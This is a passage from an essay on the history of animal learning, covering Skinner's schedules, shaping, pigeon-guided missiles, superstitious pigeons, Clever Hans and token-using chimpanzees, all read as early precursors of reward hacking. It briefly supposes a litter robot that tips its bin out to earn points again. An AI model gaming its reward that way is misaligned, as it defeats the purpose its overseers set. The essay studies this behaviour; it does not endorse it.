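Skinner's discussion contains three of the four parts of a precursor to reward hacking: a theory of reward, a gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted, and learners, one observed and one imagined, that exploit the gap. It lacks the fourth, a general warning that covers machines. Skinner raised these cases because they made it hard to prove that reward can train an involuntary response directly. He was worried about misreading an experiment, and did not present the cases as a danger in giving rewards.

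### Schedules of reinforcement

A shortage of pellets led Skinner to ask why he should reward every press, according to a foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957). A schedule of reinforcement is a rule for rewarding only some responses. Skinner called his first schedule periodic reconditioning. A teaching supplement from the 1950s, published by Lattal and Iversen, uses the later name, fixed-interval reinforcement, and defines it as rewarding a response after a set period of time.

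Skinner took two rats that had almost stopped pressing a lever because presses no longer brought food, a decline he called extinction. He then let one press produce a pellet every five minutes, while the presses in between produced nothing. After the first pellet, each rat made a short run of presses that tapered off. The run after the second pellet was longer because it began before the first run had ended. Within a few more pellets, the runs merged into a steady rate, and the slope of the line recording the presses no longer showed when the pellets had come.

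Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the rat gets a pellet every five minutes, each pellet adds 20 presses to its store, and the rat makes half of the stored presses before the next pellet. It makes 10 presses in the first five minutes, 15 in the second (10 from the new pellet and 5 from the old one), and 17 or 18 in the third. The total levels off at 20. By then the rat has 40 presses in store just after each pellet, so if the food stops, it will make twice as many as it would have after a single pellet.

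Skinner thought of rewards as filling a reserve that unrewarded responses use up. But this cannot fully explain how long animals keep responding in extinction, when rewards have stopped. Animals that received food for only some responses usually keep responding longer than animals that received it every time, even though they have had fewer rewards. A common explanation is that an animal used to long gaps between rewards takes longer to reach an unfamiliar one.

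Persistence also depends on how the animal got its food. Skinner took a rat whose pressing was thoroughly extinguished and gave it three free pellets. It pressed only five times in the next 18 minutes. He then let it earn three pellets, one for each press, and disconnected the magazine again. This time the rat made a substantial number of unrewarded presses. It had eaten the same amount in both cases, so food alone had not revived the pressing.

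With longer training on a fixed interval, the steady rate gives way to a pause after each reward and a burst of responses before the next. Skinner described the same pattern in a 1948 paper on pigeons fed regardless of what they did, reprinted as Skinner (1992). One bird, which received food every minute, waited ten seconds or more after eating and then responded rapidly until the food came.

On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of responses rather than the time elapsed. Skinner built ratchet gearing to count presses for his early experiments of this kind. An animal that must make, say, 20 presses for each pellet also tends to pause after eating, but then presses quickly until it earns the next one.

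The interval and ratio schedules reward fast pressing very differently. On the interval schedule, a rat earns a pellet for its first press after five minutes have passed since the last pellet. On the ratio schedule, it earns one for every twentieth press.

| Presses per minute | Presses in the hour | Pellets on the interval schedule | Pellets on the ratio schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 3 |
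| 4 | 240 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 480 | 12 | 24 |
| 16 | 960 | 12 | 48 |

At four presses a minute, the rat earns the same on both schedules. If it speeds up to 16, it earns four times as much on the ratio schedule but nothing extra on the interval schedule, where each pellet now takes 80 presses. A rat with a perfect sense of time could collect all 12 interval pellets with 12 presses. The pause after each reward brings the rat closer to this, because it cuts out presses that could not have produced a pellet. An experimenter who wanted continual pressing would have been wrong to choose the interval schedule, because it rewards a press at the right moment, however little the rat does in between.

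### Shaping

In his 1938 experiments, Skinner waited for the rat to press the lever for the first time. Waiting works only if the animal already does the desired act from time to time. When it doesn't, a trainer can use shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the act. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall, a trainer might first give it grain for turning towards the wall, then only for stepping closer, then for bringing its beak near the spot, and finally for pecking it.

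Skinner wrote in his 1938 book that an experimenter could arrive at a very exactly specified response by rewarding a narrower and narrower range of responses. This was part of the idea of shaping, but he traced the technique itself to an episode in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. He and two colleagues were trying to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. When no swipe came, they rewarded anything that faintly resembled one, at first just looking at the ball. Within minutes the bird was knocking the ball around the box.

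Shaping can also push an existing behavior to an extreme. The same group rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking harder, and the birds came to peck so hard that the base of the beak became inflamed. The grain depended only on the force of the peck, regardless of the bird's condition.

### Project Pigeon

The researchers were in the flour mill because they were trying to build a guided bomb. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (Skinner, 1960) recounts the history of the project, which began as a defence against bombers. In the spring of 1940, at the University of Minnesota, Skinner strapped a pigeon into a jacket that left only its head and neck free and attached it to a motorised hoist on wheels. When the bird moved its head up, down or sideways, the hoist carried it in the same direction. As someone pushed the hoist across the room, the pigeon steered itself to a bull's-eye on the far wall and ate grain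 from the centre.

The physicist Richard Tolman, Edward Tolman's brother, turned the idea down on behalf of the government's defence scientists. Skinner took it up again the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with his student Keller Breland, who later went into business as an animal trainer. Tolman rejected it again, partly because the United States had no steerable missile. In 1942, a man who wanted to put dogs in anti-submarine torpedoes pitched his idea to several companies in Minneapolis and cited the pigeons as support. None of them wanted the dogs, but the food company General Mills asked about the pigeons. It gave Skinner space in its mill and, later, engineers.

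The hoist had relied on a bird's natural way of heading for food. This did not suit a missile, because a pigeon ignored small movements of a distant target until dangerously late. In the new design, a lens projected an image of the ground onto a translucent screen in front of the bird, which earned grain for pecking at the target in the image. In one training machine, two beams of light crossed at the correct point, so a peck there interrupted both.

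The government had in mind a missile called the Pelican, a glider with movable wings. General Mills engineers used air to turn the pecks into steering signals. Four valves rested against the edges of the screen, and each peck briefly jarred them open. When the target was dead ahead, its image was in the centre of the screen, so the bird pecked there and all four valves let in equal amounts of air. If the image drifted by as little as a quarter of an inch, the pecks followed it and the valves on one side let in more air. The difference in pressure moved a flexible membrane, which sent the steering mechanism a correction in proportion to the error. The new heading brought the image back towards the centre.

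The bird was thus one component in a control loop. It supplied only the position of its pecks and did not need to know that it was steering anything. But it had to keep pecking, even though there would be no food during a real descent. On one test image, an aerial map of a city, a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. The team therefore trained the birds on a variable-ratio schedule, which gives a reward after an unpredictable number of pecks. As on any ratio schedule, faster pecking brings more grain, and the bird has little reason to pause because the next peck may always be the one rewarded. Birds trained this way followed a target for minutes without being fed. One held the imaginary missile on a single street intersection for five minutes.

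The design used three pigeons, each with its own lens and screen, so that one bird's lapse would not matter. If a missile was falling towards two ships, the birds might choose different ones. Skinner's team worked out a system that punished whichever bird disagreed with the other two, which then switched to the majority's ship at once. This was harmless if either ship would do. But because the system penalised disagreement rather than error, it would have punished the bird that was right if the other two had settled on a decoy.

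The image raised a similar question, because a pigeon could in principle have learned to peck at anything that reliably marked the rewarded spot. The team took precautions that would have helped to expose this. They showed the target in every part of the screen and recorded where each reward fell, to reveal weak areas. They taught birds to ignore patches that stood for clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and tested how the birds responded to a figure turned upside down, changed in size or colour, or set against another background. Skinner's history mentions no bird that tracked the wrong feature. In a later recollection, reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he wrote that "our pigeons behaved exactly as we wanted them to". He was not a neutral judge, but his description of the tests is consistent with that claim.

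For those tests, engineers mounted the three-bird nose on a simulator that tilted and turned like the Pelican, and moved targets back and forth across the far wall of a room. In December 1943, government observers watched the birds keep the simulator on target. In January 1944, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which had been paying for the work since June 1943, declined to extend the contract.

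Skinner appealed, and took new data to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A specialist there argued that the figures were inconsistent and that, by his equations, the device could not have produced the signals the team reported. Two days later, at a hearing before a committee of leading scientists, the specialist predicted that the reported signal would make the missile swing wildly and lose its target. By Skinner's account, the same prediction should have held for the simulator, but another scientist at the hearing had seen the birds keep it under excellent control. That was a good answer about the simulator, but secrecy rules had given Skinner's team only a rough idea of how the Pelican missile steered, and no homing device had yet steered it successfully.

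The hearing was Skinner's last chance. He had brought a pigeon in a black box, intending to let the members look in one at a time through a small tube, but there was no time, so they asked him to take off the lid. Light flooded the screen until the target was barely visible, and a ring of strangers peered in. The pigeon, which had been in its harness for 35 hours, kept pecking steadily at the image. When one scientist blocked the projector beam, it stopped instantly, and when the image returned, it resumed within a fraction of a second. Skinner recalled that by then he and his colleagues found pigeons easier to control than the physical scientists who sat on committees. He thought the perfect performance lost him the case, because the sight of a live bird reminded everyone how fantastic the proposal was. The official reason for the rejection was that the project would delay others with more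 immediate promise in combat.

No pigeon ever steered a missile in combat. After the war, the Naval Research Laboratory revived the idea as ORCON, for "organic control", and replaced the air valves with a gold electrode on the beak that touched a conducting screen. In simulations, including some with film shot from a plane approaching a ship at 600 miles an hour, a single bird tracked the target surprisingly well but occasionally lost it. Skinner had kept 30 of the original pigeons to see how long their training would last. After six years without practice, they struck the target immediately and kept pecking at it for some time without a food reward.

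## What did Skinner's superstitious pigeons show?

In Skinner's earlier experiments, rats had to move a lever to get food. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he instead fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing, and watched how their behaviour changed. He argued that a reward strengthens an act by coming soon after it, whether or not the act produced the reward. Anyone who feeds a hungry animal must therefore be training something, "even though we have paid no attention to the behavior of the organism".

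### Eight pigeons and a clock

Skinner reduced each pigeon to 75 per cent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, a clock moved a food hopper within reach and held it there for five seconds. Nothing the bird did could bring the hopper sooner or keep it away.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them, while the other two developed no clear habit. One bird made two or three counter-clockwise turns between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, sharply from right to left and then more slowly back. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The birds had shown none of these habits to any noticeable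 degree before the regular feeding began.

Skinner found 15 seconds between meals very effective in producing these habits and one minute much less so. He reasoned that two seconds after the hopper withdrew, a pigeon would be doing much the same thing each time, close to where the food had been, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage. Two meals in a row were therefore more likely to follow the same act when the interval was short. A long interval also left time for many unrewarded repetitions, which weakened the habit. Once a habit was established, however, Skinner could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept repeating its habit at a high rate with food only every two minutes.

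One bird's habit changed over many hours of being fed once a minute. It began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the bird turned its whole body to the left, and then it added a step or two. Eventually it was hopping from its right foot to its left. Skinner recorded the hops mechanically by standing the bird on a large drum that made an electrical contact at each hop.

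He then turned off the clock. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times without food before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the clock, the first meal had a slight effect and the second a larger one, and the bird returned smoothly to its old rate. He extinguished the hop again and resumed the feeding, but this time the bird began walking about the cage, and the hop never came back.

Skinner's paper offered little evidence for so striking a claim. Its only data were a single cumulative record of the hopping bird, as Fernandez and Lattal (2025) point out in *Pigeon in a Box*. In *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Steele (2019) lists what is missing, including the number of sessions and how close in time each bird's habit came to the food. The last omission matters most, because Skinner's explanation depends on what each bird was doing when the hopper appeared.

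### The feedback loop

Skinner thought the process was usually obvious to anyone watching. It has four steps:

1. The hopper happens to appear while the bird is, say, turning.
2. The food strengthens turning, so the bird turns more often.
3. Because the bird now turns more often, the next meal is more likely to arrive during or just after a turn, provided it comes before the effect of the first has worn off.
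4. That meal strengthens turning further, which makes the next coincidence more likely still.

Some turns go unrewarded and some meals follow other acts, but Skinner held that the net result was a strong habit.

The worked example of Thorndike's cat can be adapted to show how the loop could work. In this version, a pigeon can turn, toss its head or bob, and each act starts with a strength of 1. Each meal adds 1 to the strength of the act the bird has just made. If the first meal follows a turn, the chance that the second also follows a turn is 2/4, and if it does, the chance for the third is 3/5. The first three meals will therefore all follow the same act in 30 per cent of birds (1/2 × 3/5). If meals did not strengthen the acts, the figure would be 11 per cent (1/3 × 1/3).

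The cat came closer and closer to always clawing the loop, because no other act opened the door. The pigeon's food can follow any act, so the bird settles into a mixture of habits. In the long run, the most common act makes up about 61 per cent of a bird's behaviour on average, but which act it is depends on chance. Different birds should therefore develop different rituals.

Skinner compared the pigeons to people who perform rituals to change their luck at cards. He wrote that a few accidental successes are enough to keep a ritual going through many failures. He also mentioned the bowler who twists an arm and shoulder after releasing the ball, as though still steering it. He was careful to say that the bird behaves "as if" its movements brought the food. Staddon later wrote that Skinner used this "as-if" account to make readers empathize with the pigeon, and so persuaded people that accidental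 reinforcement explained many human superstitions.

### What the birds did just before the food

Other laboratories soon repeated the observation, but for more than twenty years few people studied it closely. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded when each movement occurred between meals. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Each bird had between 72 and 137 sessions of 64 meals. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to log movements in 16 categories, such as preening, flapping and pecking the floor.

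The birds showed two kinds of behaviour. Soon after a meal they turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or sidled along the wall. These "interim activities" varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval each bird switched to a "terminal response", which continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule the birds switched about six to eight seconds after a meal, and all four pecked at the wall with the food opening as their terminal response.

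The development of the pecking is even harder to reconcile with the feedback loop. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food followed this behavior more often than any other, so the loop should have made it persist. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall. Bird 49 switched between its seventh and eighth sessions on the 12-second schedule, without having pecked the wall in the earlier ones. Steele calls this a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

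The birds also tracked the times when food was likely. None of the irregular intervals lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would get nothing until at least 21 seconds had passed. Two birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap, and one of them briefly went back to circling.

Staddon and Simmelhag then made food depend on pecking a lighted key, using two of the same birds and two new ones. The sequence of behaviour hardly changed. They suggested that on schedules like this, the rule for earning food may mainly affect where a pigeon pecks, and have much less effect on whether or how often it pecks.

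Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation drew on Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food. Food makes a pigeon peck. When food comes at regular times, the passage of time signals food, and the bird starts to peck in advance. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that this left some things unexplained, including why the birds aimed their pecks at the wall and why pigeons in other laboratories kept up other habits for long periods. They also suspected that Skinner had mixed terminal responses with interim activities. His hopping bird hopped faster as the meal approached, so the hop was a terminal response, but some of the other birds' rituals may have been interim activities, which food rarely followed.

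### Rituals or foraging?

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments to settle the disagreement. They usually fed four pigeons at a time in a chamber large enough for the birds to move away from the food, with feedings every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. Every three seconds, observers noted what each bird was doing.

In the first experiment, all four birds behaved almost identically. After a meal they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall and stayed there until the next meal. While there, they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, swung their necks like pendulums, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet. This behaviour appeared within the first two sessions and included many of the rituals Skinner had described, but as parts of a pattern the birds shared. Unlike Staddon and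 Simmelhag's birds, none pecked the wall.

Timberlake and Lucas then tried to change the pattern with rewards:

- They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched all four to free food. Skinner's loop should have preserved these habits, because the free food would keep coinciding with them. They soon declined, and the usual behaviour at the wall took over, though the birds trained to turn still moved about more than the others.
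- They withheld food from four experienced birds for 12 sessions, until the birds stood nearly motionless, and then restarted the feeding. The old movements returned, whereas Skinner's bird had switched from hopping to walking.
- They gave food as soon as a bird had stayed near the hopper for three seconds. If accidental rewards had been maintaining this behaviour, reliable ones should have increased it sharply, but there was no consistent increase.
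- They fed four new birds only if they kept away from the hopper between meals. All four began by stepping and bobbing at the wall anyway, which cost them food. One carried on, while the others shifted mostly to standing further off or to circling.

The last result is the strongest evidence against the feedback loop, because accidental reward cannot strengthen an act that cancels the reward. Timberlake and Lucas warned that such tests do not entirely settle the causes, and the decline in three of the four birds shows that consequences had some influence.

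Timberlake and Lucas proposed that frequent food brings out a set of ready-made movements that pigeons use to find it. A pigeon that has just eaten seed from one spot often walks on to search nearby, which would explain the circling. To test this, they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, where a pigeon would more naturally find food. Two of the four birds then spent most of their time walking around the centre with their heads towards the floor, as pigeons do when foraging. The other two still directed some of their movements at a wall. They were less sure about this behaviour, but noted it resembled the begging of young pigeons.

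| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between free meals | 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or irregular (average 8) | 15 seconds |
| Access to food at each meal | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 seconds in most experiments |
| Typical behaviour just before food | Not reported for most birds | Pecking the wall | Bobbing, stepping and bumping along the wall |
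| Proposed cause | Accidental reward | Mainly anticipation of food | Food-seeking patterns typical of the species |

The two later studies had different results for pecking. Timberlake and Lucas saw it in one bird of another breed, and in two of their usual breed after about 20 and 45 sessions. Breed and length of training explain part of the difference. But both studies found that birds came to resemble one another just before food, when the feedback-loop explanation predicts they should differ.

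In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) gave free food to pigeons, doves and chickens and found no individual rituals, only foraging movements typical of each species. The chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, much like the dancing chicken that the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland exhibited.

### The case for Skinner

Skinner never accepted the criticism. "I am quite sure of my original observation," he wrote in a later essay, quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* pages. He had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and said that a hungry pigeon fed every twenty seconds would soon show a ritual of "unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict its form. In another extract published by the Foundation, he called accidental reinforcement some of the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning,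 and suggested that this was possibly why Staddon and Simmelhag had challenged it.

Repeating the demonstration could not answer the criticism, because the dispute was about why the birds repeated odd behaviors, not whether they did. A lecture audience watching one pigeon also cannot tell whether another would do the same.

*Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) provides better support. Two cameras tracked the heads of three pigeons 30 times a second. Given free food every 15 seconds, the birds moved back and forth by the feeder wall, as Timberlake and Lucas would expect. The experimenters then trained them to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, 3 centimetres across, near the back of the chamber, which none of them had done before. When free food resumed, the birds began to move towards the sphere after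 each meal and return to the feeder wall before the next. They were still doing this at the end of 20 to 33 sessions of free food, though one did it less consistently.

Reward therefore had a lasting effect on what the birds did early in the interval. Eldridge and colleagues also suggested why all pigeons might end the interval in the same place. Although the food came on a timer regardless of what the birds did, a bird next to the feeder could eat sooner and get more food before the hopper withdrew.

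Other studies first trained pigeons to peck a key, then delivered food whether or not they pecked. Pecking usually declined, but reviewers describe the result differently. Eldridge and colleagues wrote that the birds typically kept pecking at a reduced rate, which supports Skinner. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, emphasise that the rate often fell nearly to zero. They add that some experiments used coloured lights, which can make a pigeon peck simply because they precede food.

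Evidence of accidental reinforcement in people is also weak. In one experiment that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe, 20 students had three levers and received rewards regardless of what they did, and only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Therapists also try to reduce harmful behaviour by giving rewards, such as attention, at set times whatever the person does. If accidental reinforcement were common, this should often strengthen the harmful behaviour, but the behaviour usually decreases, and researchers have rarely reported it getting stronger. Most of these studies tracked only a few kinds of behaviour, so they could have missed a new ritual.

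On balance, Skinner was right that giving pigeons free food at regular intervals produces strange, persistent movements, but probably wrong that most of these movements arise because they happened to coincide with food. Past rewards can still influence which movements appear, especially soon after the bird eats.

### Is superstition a form of reward hacking?

Skinner's pigeons got food every 15 seconds whatever they did, so a bird that turned in circles got no more than it would have by standing still. In the terms that Skalse and colleagues use, every policy open to the bird had practically the same value on the proxy, apart from the small advantage of waiting near the feeder. This left the bird with nothing to hack. Skinner also wasn't trying to get the bird to do anything in particular, so there was no purpose for it to defeat.

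If Skinner's explanation is right, the birds made an error of credit assignment. Suppose a pigeon spends 60 per cent of its time turning. About 60 per cent of its meals will then arrive while it is turning, which looks like strong evidence that turning works. But the other 40 per cent arrive during the 40 per cent of the time when it is not turning, so food comes at the same rate whether or not the bird turns. Comparing the two rates would show that turning makes no difference, but a learner that counts only the meals that arrive during turning will keep doing it.

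Pigeons are better at judging whether they caused an event than Skinner's account implies. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), describe a 1978 experiment by Peter Killeen in which a lit key sometimes went off because a pigeon had pecked it and sometimes by itself. The pigeon then pecked one side key to report that it had turned the light off, or another to report that it hadn't, and was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Gomes-Ng and colleagues ran their own version with six pigeons and found that the birds judged best when the event was a light going off and worst when it was food, the kind of event Skinner used. Eating may have disrupted their memory of what came before.

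If Timberlake and Lucas are right, most of the movements were not errors of this kind. A pigeon can bob at the wall because food is due without having linked the bobbing to the food. The birds that stepped and bobbed at the wall when this made them miss meals did the opposite of a reward hacker, which changes its behaviour to get more reward.

Superstition and reward hacking share a mechanism in Skinner's theory. Reward strengthens whatever act it follows, whether or not the act caused the reward or was the one the trainer wanted. A rat that falls against the lever produces its pellet, though not with the press Skinner intended, while a pigeon that happens to be turning when the hopper arrives has no effect on when the food comes. The theory predicts that each animal will repeat what it did.

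The two faults can occur together. Skinner noticed that pigeons in other experiments often turned, twisted or flapped their wings between the signals that told them when a response would earn food. He thought the signals had accidentally rewarded these movements. A trainer who sets a clear task may therefore get useless movements as well as the behaviour that earns the food.

More accurate learning affects the two faults differently. The litter robot from the earlier example might happen to spin round before it earns its first point, and then spin for a minute before it bins each piece. It would then take 40 minutes rather than 20 to clear 20 pieces. If it got better at working out which acts earn points, it would stop spinning, but it would also be more likely to discover that tipping the bin out lets it earn the same points again.

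## Did laboratory animals earn rewards without doing what was wanted?

### The shrinking lick

One of Thorndike's puzzle boxes, box Z, had no mechanism for a cat to operate. A second box blocked its small opening. When the cat happened to lick itself, the experimenter pulled the second box away so the cat could leave and eat. Four cats got out by licking themselves and three others by scratching themselves. A chick got out of confinement by preening its feathers.

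After the animals learned to groom as soon as Thorndike put them in the box, their grooming became briefer and less thorough. The lick became a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratch became a rapid wave of the paw up and down for an instant. Thorndike called what remained "a mere vestige of a lick or scratch" and said he did not know the cause.

The obvious explanation is that the cats were minimising effort. A token lick opened the box as well as a thorough one and was quicker and easier. In the boxes with a loop or a lever, a cat could reduce its effort only so far, because too weak a pull didn't move the bolt. In box Z the experimenter decided what counted as a lick, and each time he accepted a slightly weaker one, he rewarded the cat for it.

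The law of effect does not predict this shrinkage by itself. Under the procedure in the earlier worked example, any act that opens the door gains 1 in strength. If thorough and token licks both open it, chance determines which becomes stronger, and some cats should have ended up washing at length. But Thorndike saw a tendency to shrink in all these cases, so something must have favoured the smaller movement. Perhaps effort is mildly unpleasant. Or perhaps the reward worked better after a short lick because it came sooner after the movement began, which would fit Skinner's later finding that even a short delay weakens a reward.

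Least effort does not easily explain why a cat did not immediately lick again when a feeble lick failed to open the box. A cat that had pressed a thumb-latch without success would press it again at once. An animal that was only saving itself trouble should have licked a second time, perhaps a little harder. Thorndike wrote that he did not know the reason for this either.

A rival explanation is that food is a poor reward for grooming. A cat normally scratches because its skin itches, and a hungry cat in a box may have no itch. In 1975 Sara Shettleworth gave hungry golden hamsters food for different natural acts. Food greatly increased digging, rearing up and scrabbling at the wall, but had little effect on face-washing or scratching. In 1978 Pearce, Colwill and Hall rewarded rats for scratching, and had more success when the rats wore a collar that irritated the neck. On this account, the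 cat's lick shrank because food could not produce the full movement without the dirt or itch that normally causes it.

The two explanations are compatible, since a cat with no itch has more reason to cut a scratch short. But the collar experiment suggests that least effort is not the full explanation, because a collar does not make scratching easier.

Box Z is only a partial case of reward hacking. Thorndike was testing whether a cat could connect grooming with release, and a vestige of a lick showed this as well as a proper wash would have. It would have been a full case if he had wanted clean cats, because he would have been giving fish to cats that were still dirty.

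### The horse that could do arithmetic

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent about four years trying to educate a horse named Hans, rewarding correct answers with bread or carrots. He set wooden pins in front of Hans, said how many there were, and guided the horse's foot through the right number of taps. To teach addition, he hid some of the pins under a cloth, then lifted it and said "and".

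By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, work with fractions, spell, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. He could do this for strangers when von Osten was away. In September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist in the group, then organised a fuller investigation from 13 October to 29 November. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments, comparing questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*).

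To test reading, someone held up a numbered card that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. They then repeated the problem with the answer known.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number from a card | 98 per cent of 42 tests | 8 per cent of 49 tests |
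| Finding a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame (eight problems) | All | None |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the last column to chance. When von Osten held up an 8 without knowing the number, Hans tapped 14, but Hans tapped 8 once von Osten knew it. In a memory test, Hans indicated that Wednesday was the fourteenth day of the week.

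Hans was evidently getting help, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out whether he saw it. The horse got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 50 of 56 when he could. He had never resisted being tied before, but with the blinders on he raved and tore at the lines to see the questioner. As far as anyone could tell, he never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

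Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, a person leaned slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the person's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans drew his foot back about three-tenths of a second later. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst had been giving the signals too, and noticed his own only after he had seen von Osten's.

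Pfungst proved the point by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. Another 25 or so tests of this kind gave similar results. Hans even began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. Beyond four and a half metres, Hans got nothing right.

Small errors of timing helped make the horse look thoughtful. If the questioner's head moved a moment late, when Hans was already bringing his foot down for one more tap, he could still pull it back before it touched the ground. Spectators thought he had noticed he was about to make a mistake and corrected himself.

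### How carrots taught Hans to watch heads

Pfungst had not seen the early lessons, so his account of how Hans learned the signals is a reconstruction. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Von Osten tells Hans to tap three times and bends forward to watch.
2. At the third tap, he straightens up without noticing it.
3. The movement startles the horse, which sometimes stops and sometimes keeps tapping.
4. Hans gets a carrot only when he stops, so stopping at the movement grows more frequent.

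The lessons sometimes used pins and sometimes balls, along with spoken numbers that meant nothing to a horse. The only constant was the final movement of the teacher, von Osten. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements became smaller, so the horse had to respond to subtler signals. When Hans had to relearn after the tests with blinders, the movements became larger again. This resembles shaping, which Skinner later used deliberately, but von Osten did not know he was doing it.

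Clever Hans fits the idea of reward hacking much better than box Z does. Von Osten wanted a horse that could calculate, but he gave carrots when Hans stopped tapping at the right moment, and Hans found a way to do that without calculating. Pfungst distinguished this from ordinary training because nobody had chosen the signals that worked, but he saw that the distinction mattered only to people. "The animal knows nothing of human purposes", he wrote. For Hans, circus training would have differed only in the use of a whip.

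Von Osten also could not discover the fault by counting how often the horse earned a carrot. A horse that could add and a horse that watched people's heads would both earn nearly every carrot as long as the questioner knew the answers, so years of success were very weak evidence that the horse could do arithmetic. The simplest way to tell the two apart was to ask a question to which nobody knew the answer, and even the September commission had not tried this systematically.

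Von Osten had noticed one of the signals. He told Hans to count to seven and announced that he would stand up straight at five. He did this five times, and each time Hans stopped when von Osten stood up. Von Osten thought this was a whim he would eventually cure, and later decided it was incurable. He also stuck so closely to his lesson plan that he never asked about anything he had not taught. Pfungst thought that a question about the logarithm of 1,000 would have exposed the problem, because Hans would have answered it as easily as any other.

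Hans is a less certain case than the cats in box Z. The cats could have licked themselves properly, but there is no evidence that Hans could have learned arithmetic. Still, the definition of reward hacking does not require an animal to neglect a task it could do in favour of an easier one. Von Osten offered carrots because he wanted a horse that could reason, and Hans earned them in a way that defeated that purpose.

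In his conclusion, Pfungst called the horse's habits "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". His book contains three of the four parts of a precursor: a learner that responds to reward, an explicit gap between what was taught and what was learned, and a detailed account of how the learner used that gap. He also compared the case to table-rapping and divining rods, in which people cause a movement themselves and credit it to an outside intelligence. These comparisons served as a warning to observers about their own involuntary movements, not as a general warning about rewards that would cover a machine.

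### Poker chips for grapes

Hans's owner used the horse's taps as evidence of thought. Another group of experimenters openly substituted tokens for food when rewarding chimpanzees. A token is an unusually concrete proxy because an animal can hold it in its hand.

In work published in 1936, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology to use a slot machine. The magazine Natural History described it in 1947 as delivering one ripe grape for each poker chip. Some of the animals learned very quickly. Wolfe wanted to know whether the chips could then serve as rewards themselves. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite his study and a 1937 study by Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond to tokens much as they do to food.

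The machine rewarded apes for inserting a chip, which was also what Wolfe wanted them to do. An ape could have earned a reward without doing what Wolfe wanted by inserting a worthless object that the machine accepted as a chip, but published summaries of Wolfe's work do not describe this. The closest case is the behaviour of Trader, a chimpanzee in an experiment inspired by Wolfe's.

Trader sometimes offered yellow chips, which were worth nothing. Natural History suggested that he seemed to choose them deliberately, and joked that he must have Yankee blood and liked making a deal even without a profit. But he usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food. A well-fed ape has little to lose by offering the wrong chip, so carelessness would explain it as well as cunning. In either case, it was not reward hacking, because the yellow chips did not get him any food.

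Much later, Brosnan and de Waal found a different problem in a barter experiment. They gave chimpanzees two kinds of token that could be exchanged for two kinds of food. The chimpanzees tended to return the more valuable token whichever food was on offer, because they went by the token's worth, and so they missed food they could have gotten by returning the matching token. This resembles reward hacking in that the chimpanzees gave too much weight to a stand-in, but here the mistake harmed the chimpanzees themselves.

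Psychologists of the time argued mainly about whether a chip meant anything to a chimpanzee. Skinner recalled in *Cumulative Record* that some writers took the use of poker chips as a sign of higher mental processes, with the chip acting as a symbol. He trained a rat to behave similarly, to show that operant conditioning was enough to explain the behavior. If he was right, an animal could work for a proxy without knowing what it stood for. But his rat, like Wolfe's chimpanzees, was doing what the experimenter wanted.

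### The needle and the fruit

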